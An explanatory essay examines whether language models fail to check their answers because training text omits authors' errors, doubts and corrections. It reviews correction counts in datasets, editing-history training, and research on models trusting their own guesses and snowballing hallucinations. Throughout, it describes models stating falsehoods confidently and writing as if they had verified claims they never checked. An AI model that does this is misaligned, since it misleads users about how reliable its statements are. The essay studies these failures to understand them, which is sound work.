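# Do language models skip checking because their training text leaves it out?

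## What does finished text leave out, and what might a model learn from that?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. One possible explanation starts with how the training text was written. An author writing up the solution to a school maths problem might write a wrong line, reread it, see that it doesn't follow from the line above, and delete it. The page she publishes shows neither the error nor the rereading that caught it. A model that trains on the page gets only the correct lines, as if she had written them that way the first time.

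Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in a footnote to *Physics of Language Models* that writers who notice an error afterwards "simply delete the error line". They conjecture that models seldom correct themselves in mid-answer because people rarely publish a wrong sentence followed at once by its correction, which leaves models few examples to learn from. They went on to train models on text with the mistakes left in.

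Finished text leaves out more than deleted errors. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. Its example is the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". The remark relies on a comparison with metamorphosis and on the knowledge that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, learned from a great mass of human writing. The example is a little unfair to Hinton, who had just explained the caterpillar half of the comparison. Ruan and colleagues point to the background knowledge and steps of reasoning missing from published text, and they worry that models need far more text than people do to learn the same things. This concern differs from the one about deleted errors, but both arise because finished text omits the work that produced it.

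Finished text means writing as published, without the author's lookups, doubts and deleted errors. Checking means any act that tests a statement before someone relies on it, such as recalculating, rereading, looking something up or running code.

### An old complaint about scientific papers

Scientists noticed the gap long before anyone trained a model on their papers. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a talk for BBC radio, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, meaning that papers misrepresent the scientist's thinking, not that they misreport facts. In the standard format, the results section presents observations as though the scientist had no expectations, and the scientist waits until the discussion to pretend to wonder whether they mean anything. Medawar traced this format to a theory he associated with John Stuart Mill, that general truths grow out of unprejudiced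 observation. In practice, he argued, a scientist starts with an expectation, reached by something close to guesswork, and uses it to decide which experiments are worth doing. If the experiments contradict the expectation, the scientist has to revise or abandon it. Medawar proposed moving the discussion to the front of the paper.

Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, finds the charge still largely fair. The data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment anyone ran, and the roads nobody took leave no trace. (Tregoning dates the talk to 1963. The BBC's *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* (1964), a programme listing for 4 January 1964, marks a second broadcast, which would explain why copies of the text carry the later year.)

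The complaint only partly fits language models, because a paper hides the guessing but does publish one kind of check, the experiment itself. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* recounts how Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery (how someone came upon a result) from the context of justification (the grounds on which others should accept it). He illustrated the distinction with the difference between finding a theorem and presenting it in public. Finished text contains a lot of justification, so proofs and papers give a model many examples of valid steps. They rarely show a justification that failed, how somebody noticed, and what they did next.

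### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that token's probability. The procedure reduces the sum of −log *p* over the whole body of text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A line the author deleted and ten minutes the author spent checking an encyclopaedia add no tokens to the text, so they contribute nothing to the sum.

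OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that pretraining text carries no labels of true or false, and that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. If a text kept an error and corrected it immediately afterward, the correction would serve roughly as such a label.

Pretraining yields a base model that is good at continuing text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which are often finished text too, because their writers tidied them first. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from human preferences or, in maths and programming, from an automatic test of correctness. The model therefore learns partly from its own mistakes, which it cannot do when pretraining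 on other people's text.

Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are those that developers have trained to produce long traces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two answers, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a trace immediately answers that this is a sugar cube, then goes through the clues to show that the answer fits, explaining that a sugar cube is white but appears dark in a cup of coffee. This explanation looks like a check, but the model had already given its answer. The reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settles on the coffee bean, mainly because of the "morning light". Its reason for rejecting the pencil is garbled,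 but it did compare several candidates with the clues before choosing one.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. When researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. (At most one of three different titles can be right, so asking again and comparing the answers was a usable check even without a library. The researchers did the comparing.)

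Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives statements 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true; when a model is overconfident, fewer are true than its confidence implies. The confidence may be a figure the model states or a probability inside it, and the two can differ. For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday, any given date has about one chance in 365 of being right, and the model may internally assign it that probability. If it then writes "September 10" without qualification, the internal probability is well calibrated, but the sentence is very probably a hallucination. The model could instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

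*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, attributes hallucinations to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This competes with the explanation based on finished text, since such rewards would push a model to guess regardless of what its pretraining text looked like.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

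"Models don't check because nobody shows them checking" sounds like a single hypothesis. It contains at least three claims, and the evidence could favour one of them without the others:

1. Models cannot check.
2. Models can check but do not start to.
3. Models write as if they had checked.

Finished text could plausibly cause any of these. If errors and repairs are missing from the page, a model may never learn how to find a mistake. Or it may learn how, since textbooks explain how to check a sum, but still lack examples of writers stopping to do it. Finished text also gives a model many examples of an assured tone. An encyclopaedia writer looks up a fact before stating it flatly, and a model can learn to write the same kind of sentence without looking anything up.

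The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model will lack the ability to check because its training text leaves checking out. Predicting a page can require more than writing it did. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author picked the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factor the product, which is much harder. Similarly, predicting the next line of a correct solution may require working out which line is correct, which is close to checking. Pretraining on clean pages could therefore teach a model some of what it needs to perform checks that the pages never show. But a model doesn't necessarily learn an ability just because it would need that ability to predict the text. It is unlikely to learn to factor very large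 numbers from a list of them in its training text, and will instead predict the factors badly and learn from other text.

Psychologists have met the same puzzle in children. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) reviews research on why young children remember less than older ones, and explains two terms that John Flavell introduced. A child with a *production deficiency* does not spontaneously use a suitable memory strategy, such as rehearsing a list, but can use it after training and then remembers more. A child with a *mediational deficiency* uses the strategy, unasked or on instruction, but does not benefit from it. Researchers can tell the two apart by training or instructing the child to use the strategy and seeing whether performance improves.

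The same test works for models if it is designed carefully. A researcher would give the model an answer, a clear instruction to check it, and whatever the check requires, such as a search engine for a dissertation title, but no hint about whether the answer is wrong. Some of the answers must be correct, because otherwise a model that calls everything an error would get a perfect score. Sorting right answers from wrong ones well would be evidence that the model can check, and doing no better than chance would be evidence that it can't. Either result applies only to the kind of check tested, since a model might recalculate sums reliably but have no way to check a date.

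If models can check their answers but don't start to on their own, the same model should do clearly better on the same questions after a neutral nudge, such as an instruction to check its answer. If it goes through the steps of checking and does no better, the evidence points to inability. If models already check without being asked wherever checking is needed, the claim is wrong. The nudge has to be slight, because telling a model that line three is wrong gives it the result of a check. Long training may also teach the skill that the researcher meant to reveal. The definition of a production deficiency has this weakness, since it allows the child to be trained first.

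A model that writes no visible check may still be computing something relevant that doesn't appear in its output. Brown and DeLoache criticized the standard experiment in their own field on similar grounds, because it recorded whether a child used one particular strategy and left researchers with no idea what the other children were doing instead.

Knowing about a check is also different from being able to carry it out. In *Knowledge vs. Action*, Foerst, Klug and colleagues (2017) surveyed students at the University of Vienna and found that they recognised good study strategies more often than they reported using them. Some students said that a strategy was too arduous or that they saw no benefit in the situation. Others said that they could not use it effectively, which looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of habit. A model's ability to describe how to verify a calculation is therefore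 weak evidence that it can or will do so. The students' answers also suggest that a model may fail to start a check for different reasons, either because nothing marks the occasion as one for checking or because its training made the extra work not worth doing.

We can test whether models write as if they had checked by comparing their words with a record of what they did. The clearest evidence would be a sentence reporting a lookup when the log contains none. A milder sign is unhedged wording, or high stated confidence, on statements that turn out false more often than that confidence implies. This sign is more open to dispute, because an unhedged sentence doesn't literally report a check; readers assume one from their experience of books. Wording that became more tentative whenever no check had taken place would count against the claim. A correct answer doesn't settle the question, because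 a model can give the right dissertation title as confidently as a librarian who had looked it up, without having done so itself.

A model may be unable to do a given kind of check, or it may be able to do it but not start. These two faults exclude each other, but either can occur with unjustified confidence, and each of the three needs its own repair. A model that can't check needs a new skill, or a tool that does the part it can't do. A model that can check but doesn't start needs a trigger, such as an instruction or a reward that makes the extra work worthwhile. A model that writes with unjustified confidence needs to assert less, by stating a lower confidence, abstaining, or reporting only checks that took place.

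A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If a model lacks the skill to check, adding a trigger for checking will probably produce more text like the defence of the sugar cube, which makes an answer look more trustworthy without improving it. If the model could have checked, teaching it caution will make it withhold answers it could have found. Caution does have the advantage of not requiring that skill. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

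## How rare are doubt and correction in training data?

The idea that models skip checking because they train on finished text assumes that they rarely see anyone doubt or correct a statement. Two papers have counted such passages, one in pretraining text and the other in the example answers used for post-training, but neither covers the ordinary web.

### Checks in mathematical web pages

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why some models gain much more than others from reinforcement learning. They suspected that the difference came from habits the models already had, and looked for four such habits in pretraining text. Verification means checking an intermediate result, and backtracking means dropping an approach after noticing that it fails. The other two, splitting a problem into subgoals and working backward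 from the desired result, are ways of planning rather than checking.

The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text. They gave a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, examples of each habit and used it to count the distinct occurrences in each document. They report that verification and backtracking "appear infrequently", even though both collections are meant to improve models' mathematical reasoning.

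A count like this can be too low or too high. The reader model can only find checks that are written down, and it might overlook a terse one such as "substituting back gives 12, as required". It could also mistake a proof by contradiction for backtracking, since the proof states an assumption and then rejects it, although the author never believed the assumption. Gandhi and colleagues chose their reader model as a compromise between speed, ability and cost, so some errors of both kinds are likely.

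Mathematical pages are also a small and unusual part of the web. They seem a good place to look for checks, because readers can redo the calculations. If checks are uncommon there, they are probably uncommon in recipes and product descriptions too. This is much less certain for discussion pages, where people often contradict each other. As of 2026, there seems to be no comparable count for general web text.

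### Correction markers in example answers

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used a simpler method. He counted correction markers, words that often open a correction, in eight post-training data sets. The seven markers were "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Five of the data sets contain ordinary assistant answers, and the other three are for training reasoning models.

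| Markers per example | 1st percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback, Tulu 3 (the same for each) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 1 | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 14 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

At least half of the ordinary answers contain no markers, while the typical example in OpenThoughts3 contains 170. The exception is s1K-1.1, a reasoning set with a median of zero. That is surprising for a collection of long reasoning traces, and it may depend on which part of each example the count covered.

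The word list can overcount corrections, because "But" and "However" usually mark a contrast and "No" may simply answer a question. In the ordinary sets, the count is close to zero even with these false positives, which strengthens the finding that corrections are rare there. Missed corrections are a greater concern in those sets, because the list lacks "Actually", "Sorry" and "Let me check", and an answer can test a result without any of these words.

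For the reasoning sets, false alarms matter more. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examines how often a recheck in a reasoning trace finds anything wrong.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* used GPT-5 to classify the rechecks in traces from Qwen3-8B. Most confirmed a step that was already right, and the paper treats these as waste. But confirming a correct step is still checking, so the 170 markers can be evidence of a lot of checking without being evidence of many corrections.

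Length accounts for some of the difference too, because reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary answers. If an OpenThoughts3 trace runs to 10,000 words, its 170 markers come to 17 per thousand words. At that rate a 200-word answer would contain three or four, so length alone wouldn't explain why the median answer has none. If a Mixture-of-Thoughts trace runs to 5,000 words, the same calculation gives only about one marker in a 200-word answer, so length could explain a good part of that gap.

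Tsui attributes the polish of ordinary answers to the people who write and rate example answers, who strongly prefer text without errors. Developers also generate examples with models, but these models learned from human examples and preferences, so their answers have the same polish. Reasoning models wrote the traces in the reasoning sets, which contain many markers, and Tsui attributes these models' habit of correcting themselves to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The text in the table that shows the most doubt therefore comes from models, and it is weak evidence of how often people write down their doubts.

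### Text that keeps its mistakes

Some published text preserves both errors and their corrections. In a forum thread, one person posts a wrong answer, another objects, and the first concedes. Errata list a book's mistakes beside the corrections. Code reviews contain objections to a proposed change, and an unedited lecture transcript may show the speaker noticing a missing minus sign.

In most of these cases, one person makes the mistake and someone else catches it. A model trained on them learns to correct other people, which is not quite the same as checking its own work. This would fit Tsui's finding that models correct an error far more readily in a user's message than in their own answer.

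Much of the richest record of correction also never reaches the model. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, usually with a comment from the editor, but web crawlers that collect training data normally fetch only the current version. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, point out that edit histories are hard to obtain from such crawls, and complain that models therefore learn to produce only the final result. They trained a model on about five million Wikipedia edits. For each edit, the model received the old text and up to three reference documents, and learned to produce a short plan, such as "fix grammar errors", followed by the new text.

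The training made the model a good editor. On six editing tasks, it averaged 42.0 on a score that compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with a human editor's choices. The best competitor built on the same base model scored 24.1. The trained model was less good at deciding for itself what to change. On Wikipedia edits outside its training data, its changes overlapped with the human editor's by 26% when it had both the editor's comment and the reference documents, and by 15% in a version that had neither. These figures understate the model's skill because an editor's change is rarely the only good one. More rounds of editing did not always help. In a task that asked for the removal of biased wording, a variant of the model produced exactly the expected sentence 32.7% of the time after one round and 12.4% after three.

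Even this data omits a lot of checking. Schick and colleagues removed edits that someone later reverted, which is a sensible defence against vandalism but also discards some clear cases of someone catching a mistake. They also supplied the reference documents ready-made, so their work doesn't cover the research an editor does before making a change.

Programmers leave a better record of their errors. Each change they save to a shared project, called a "commit", includes the code before and after and a message about the purpose. For *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected almost four terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages and filtered them down to two gigabytes with clear messages. About a fifth of the Python commits in the filtered set fix bugs.

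The researchers then fine-tuned StarCoder, a model for writing code, on 5,000 of these commits and a set of chat dialogues. They planted bugs by hand in 164 short programs and gave the model each faulty program with the tests it should pass. The original StarCoder repaired 8.7% of the Python programs at the first attempt, and the fine-tuned model repaired 30.4%. Fine-tuning on the chat dialogues alone helped much less, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the commits. However, the researchers indicated in the instruction that each program had a bug. The experiment is good evidence that training on records of repairs makes a model better at repairing code, but it leaves open whether such training also makes a model more likely to look for errors in its own code when no one has pointed them out.

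### What authors delete

Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ScholaWrite*, came closest to recording what finished text leaves out. For four months, they logged the typing of ten computer science graduate students who were writing papers in an online editor. The log contains 61,504 writing actions from five projects that each led to a public paper. The writers added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, more than one for every two added.

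Very little of this activity corrected facts. The researchers labelled each action with its purpose, and only 0.7%, roughly 430 actions, fell under scientific accuracy, for example changing a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68. Edits for clarity made up 11.5%. Most of the revision in this kind of writing went into wording and arrangement. But the log covers only the editor, so it can omit checks made elsewhere. If a student reran an experiment in another window and found that the correlation was wrong, the log would contain the new number but not how the student came to doubt the old one.

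Le and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the log, then had it revise the abstracts of four prize-winning papers over 100 rounds. In each round, the model generated a purpose for its next edit, then made the edit. Compared with the original Llama, it switched between drafting and revising in a way more like the students, and it used a wider range of purposes. But all three human judges favoured the original model for fluency and coherence, and only about 16 of the fine-tuned model's 100 edits matched their stated purpose, against 38 for the original.

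Real editing histories are scarce, so some researchers generate artificial ones. Schick and colleagues trained a second model to undo edits, which let them generate an earlier draft for a text that had none. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) describes how to turn finished programs into sequences of edits using a linter, a tool that flags likely errors in code without running it. Training on these sequences made models better at writing programs. But a generated history shows one way someone could have arrived at the text, and it lacks the author's actual mistakes and whatever exposed them.

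### How rare is too rare?

Examples of self-correction could be rare in training data and still numerous. If one page in 10,000 showed its author catching a mistake, a billion pages would contain 100,000 such examples. Tsui greatly reduced one model's failure to correct itself by fine-tuning it on just 5,306 reasoning traces. He also suspects that models learn during pretraining what tends to follow a word like "Wait", which would require some examples in the text.

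The share of errors that are corrected in the text may matter more than the number of corrections. Pretraining pushes a model to predict each continuation about as often as it occurs in similar text. Suppose that only one in a thousand published errors is followed by a correction, and the text carries on as normal after the rest. A model that has learned this pattern well will usually carry on after its own errors too, even if it has seen enough corrections to know how to write one. On this reasoning, the scarcity of corrections would do more to keep models from starting a check than to make them unable to perform one.

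Neither count measures the share of mistakes that get corrected. Gandhi and colleagues counted checks per document and Tsui counted markers per example, so a low count could just mean that the text had few mistakes to correct. To find the share, someone would have to collect errors that survived into published text and see how often the same text later corrects them.

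## How could a missing check become a confident falsehood?

If authors rarely correct their errors in print, a model may learn to continue after its own errors without correcting them. This could explain why a false statement survives, but not why the model becomes more confident in it. According to *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the confidence could arise because a model that learns by imitating a better-informed expert can mistake its own choices for evidence about the world.

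### The expert who knew which box to open

Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with either arrangement equally likely. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns from a long record of such games, which includes the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

The box the expert opens always contains the prize, so the model learns that whenever the expert opens box *a*, the prize will be there. In symbols, P(O=1 | a) = 1, where O=1 means finding the prize and the bar means "given that". This is correct as a prediction about the expert.

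When the model then has to play, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because the expert in the record opens each box half the time. The game now looks exactly like the recorded games in which the expert opened box 1, so the model predicts the prize with certainty. The right probability is one half, because nobody has told the model where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues write the right answer with the "do" operator, a notation for cause and effect. In plain words, do(a) means that the choice of box *a* came from outside the usual process, without the knowledge that normally lies behind it. Watching the expert open box 1 tells an onlooker where the prize is. Opening box 1 on the toss of a coin tells nobody anything until the lid is up. Both probabilities average over the two places where the prize could be:

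- P(O=1 | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, because an expert's choice of box *a* means that the prize is certainly there.
- P(O=1 | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, because a blind choice leaves the two places equally likely.

A second example, with five slot machines, shows why meeting a few frogs may not correct the model. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model doesn't know which machine is best, plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third. But the model also counts its own play as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six, so they double after a loss. In one simulated run, machine 1 was the best, but the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When Ortega and colleagues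 had the model treat its plays as interventions, it ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three of their runs.

### When the choice is a sentence

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to text. A user asks who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell" with low confidence. The model predicts each next word from all the text so far, including its own guess. In its training text, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the title page. The name "Maxwell" therefore becomes evidence that Maxwell is the author, and the model goes on to write about Maxwell's paper as though it had checked the title page.

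The author's lookup, which the finished text doesn't show, corresponds to the message to the expert. The model learns how much a reader can infer from a published sentence, then infers as much from a sentence nobody checked.

The effect can be less extreme than in the boxes example, because authors also make mistakes and a model can learn how often. If authors who state a birthday flatly are right 95% of the time, a model that has just guessed a birthday would be about 95% sure of it, even though the guess had a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Ortega and colleagues expect little trouble when the prompt reveals what the expert knew, as it would if the user pasted in the title page. A model could also learn that the writer in a chat is a chatbot, whose flat statements deserve less trust than an encyclopaedia's. The argument doesn't show how well models learn this.

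Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) applies similar reasoning to the decision to check. A model that imitates people asks questions about as often as they do. If they have information the model lacks, it asks too rarely, guesses instead, and acts as confidently as they would. Similarly, a model that is worse than people at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. On this account, a model may fail to check even when it can, because it imitates writers who needed to check less often.

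### Do language models trust their own guesses?

If the argument is right, a model will defend a falsehood that it would reject in another context. Zhang, Press and colleagues found this in the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

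ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. When the models were shown the false claims from their explanations separately, ChatGPT rejected about two-thirds and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. The rejection figures probably overstate somewhat how well the models can check claims. The correct reply about any proposed factor of a prime was "no", so a model that leaned towards "no" would have scored well without calculating.

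The two-box argument fits these answers well. Someone who writes "No, it isn't prime" has normally found a factor first, so a "No" implies that a factor exists, and the model supplies one. Zhang and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that models learn to continue text consistently with what came before, and that their training text was written by people and doesn't include the models' own mistakes. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

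In a cleaner test, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then got a chance to change its answer, sometimes after advice from an invented second model. The researchers left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The model's own answer adds no information about the city, so seeing it should make no difference. But the model switched 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When it could see its answer and the adviser offered no answer, it never switched, and its confidence in its first answer rose. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same bias.

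This is close to a direct measurement of the gap between P(O=1 | a) and P(O=1 | do(a)), although a simple tendency to stay consistent would again produce something similar. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which neither explanation predicts. So although the models tend to stick to their guesses, an outside objection can make them change their answer, sometimes too easily.

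Both experiments used short answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked each factual claim in long ones. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the chance that a supported claim was immediately followed by an unsupported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. But an unsupported claim raised the chance of another by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

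Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but this is true only in relative terms. Multiplying the figures gives about an 80% chance that the smallest model follows one unsupported claim with another, and about 50% for the largest, so the larger model still recovers more often. The first error raises that chance by about 6 percentage points in the smallest model and about 21 in the largest. Some of this effect may reflect the topic, since a model that invents one fact about an obscure person will probably need to invent the next. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but an answer can still move from familiar material to unfamiliar.

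The same study has better evidence on confidence. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on later unsupported claims in a run than on the first, and the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. It is therefore less useful for detecting unsupported claims after the first one. This is what one would expect if the model treated the first claim as a premise.

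Medical conversations show a similar difference between making a false claim and keeping it. In *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models, withholding or delaying evidence had little effect on how often models introduced unsupported claims. It mainly made them carry such claims into later turns and base further reasoning on them.

Earlier errors can also make a model less accurate when the prompt states everything it needs and leaves nothing to infer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a step as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models still did worse at turn 100 when the history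 contained more errors.

This may happen because the model treats the errors as evidence about the writer. A transcript full of mistakes is likely to contain more, so the model continues it with more mistakes. Misplaced trust in an earlier total can't explain the effect. Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a model infers from past actions what sort of agent is acting. Larger models were no less prone to the effect in the running totals, but reasoning models were unaffected by the errors in their history. They may have redone the sum each time, or their training on their own answers may have taught them not to continue a pattern of mistakes.

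### Where does the first guess come from?

The model with the boxes guesses because the expert always opened one, and the record contains no game in which a player said "I don't know where it is" and left both shut. Similarly, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), part of the online material for a book on the dangers of AI, points out that no lawyer files a brief stating that they don't know the relevant cases. When a model that doesn't know the cases has to continue a brief, an invented citation looks more like part of a real brief than an admission of ignorance does.

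The order of finished text also contributes, because writers often work out a yes-or-no answer and then put it first. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, before writing any working. When the flight list is long enough or the number large enough, a model of this type can't reliably compute the answer in that single step. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the errors from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing still occurred when the working came first, as GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them it relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Reasoning models now write out their working by default, so these error rates are out of date.

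These points explain why a model answers at all, but a statistical account is needed to explain which facts it will get wrong and how often. In the two-box argument, the fault lies in what the model predicts after it guesses. The guess itself is not a fault, because someone who must open a box and knows nothing can do no better than pick one.

In 2023 OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that post-training makes the guessing worse. According to a report on his talk by The Decoder, a technology news site, the problem comes from example answers that contain facts the model never learned. Suppose one example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". If the model already knows this fact, it learns to report what it knows, but if it doesn't, it learns to produce a film title anyway. The people who write the examples can't tell the two cases apart, because they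 don't know what the model knows.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (April 2023), concluding that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". He allows that the model might only memorise the new fact, which does no harm, but he sees a danger if it generalises. A reader objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this held only for the largest version.

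In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea experimentally. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, a large set of factual questions 170 times each and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. When trained only on unknown facts, the model scored 95.6% on the facts it knew best if training stopped at the best moment, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

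When the researchers stopped training early, the unknown facts did almost no damage. Developers have good reason to avoid training for longer than that, which limits how much of the hallucination in released models this mechanism can explain. The experiment also measured something slightly different from what Schulman and Goldberg had predicted. They expected a model to make up answers it lacked, but the clearest damage was to the model's recall of facts it had already learned.

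A follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), suggests another cause for that damage. The researchers invented people with birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study, taught a small Qwen model some of these facts, and then fine-tuned it on others. When every fact of one type, such as subject of study, was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the fine-tuning data also included some known facts of that type. Training on the new facts had weakened the model's attention to the person's name, so its answers depended more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

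This result doesn't refute Schulman, because a model that ignores the name and offers a plausible subject is, in a sense, guessing. But the errors spread most readily to questions with similar wording, even where the meaning differed, and a general lesson that making things up is acceptable wouldn't obviously spread that way. Imitating a better-informed writer may well teach a model to guess, but the evidence for that from these experiments is weaker than the evidence that models stand by a guess, which comes from the tests with visible and hidden answers.

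The example answers are also easy to fix. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Across all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell only from 43% to about 36%.

### Why more of the same text does not help

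Training on another million recorded games, in which the expert always opens the right box, would make the model surer that an opened box contains the prize, but no better at handling a choice of its own. The model already predicts its training text well. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem isn't a shortage of data, and Douglas and colleagues add that a larger model won't solve it either.

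Training text could help if it included the message to the expert along with the expert's choice. The model could then learn that the choice depends on the message, and seeing a choice would no longer add any information. For a paper's author, the text would show the title page before the name. The model would still need a title page to look at when it had to name an author itself.

The other remedy is to train the model on its own attempts. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's writing goes back into its training text, relearning from it will only confirm the model's delusions, whereas Douglas and colleagues find that retraining a model on its own output removes them. The difference is whether the new data records how the attempt turned out. For example, a game that ends with the lock still shut looks different from the expert's games, but a web page on which a model named Maxwell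 as the author looks like any other page.

Douglas and colleagues used a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so a small model trained on these games learned the ten fixed settings, guessed the other five, and predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, with the failures labelled. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. In their formal version of the problem, such retraining removes the fault entirely.

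The model's success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining removed the model's false confidence, but it couldn't help the model find the next code, because nothing in its own games could reveal it. Douglas and colleagues did not test this retraining on full-scale language models, but they point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a model on its own answers. That training can only have the same effect if confident falsehoods are scored as failures. A human rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper may give "Maxwell" full marks.

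## What else causes hallucination and overconfidence?

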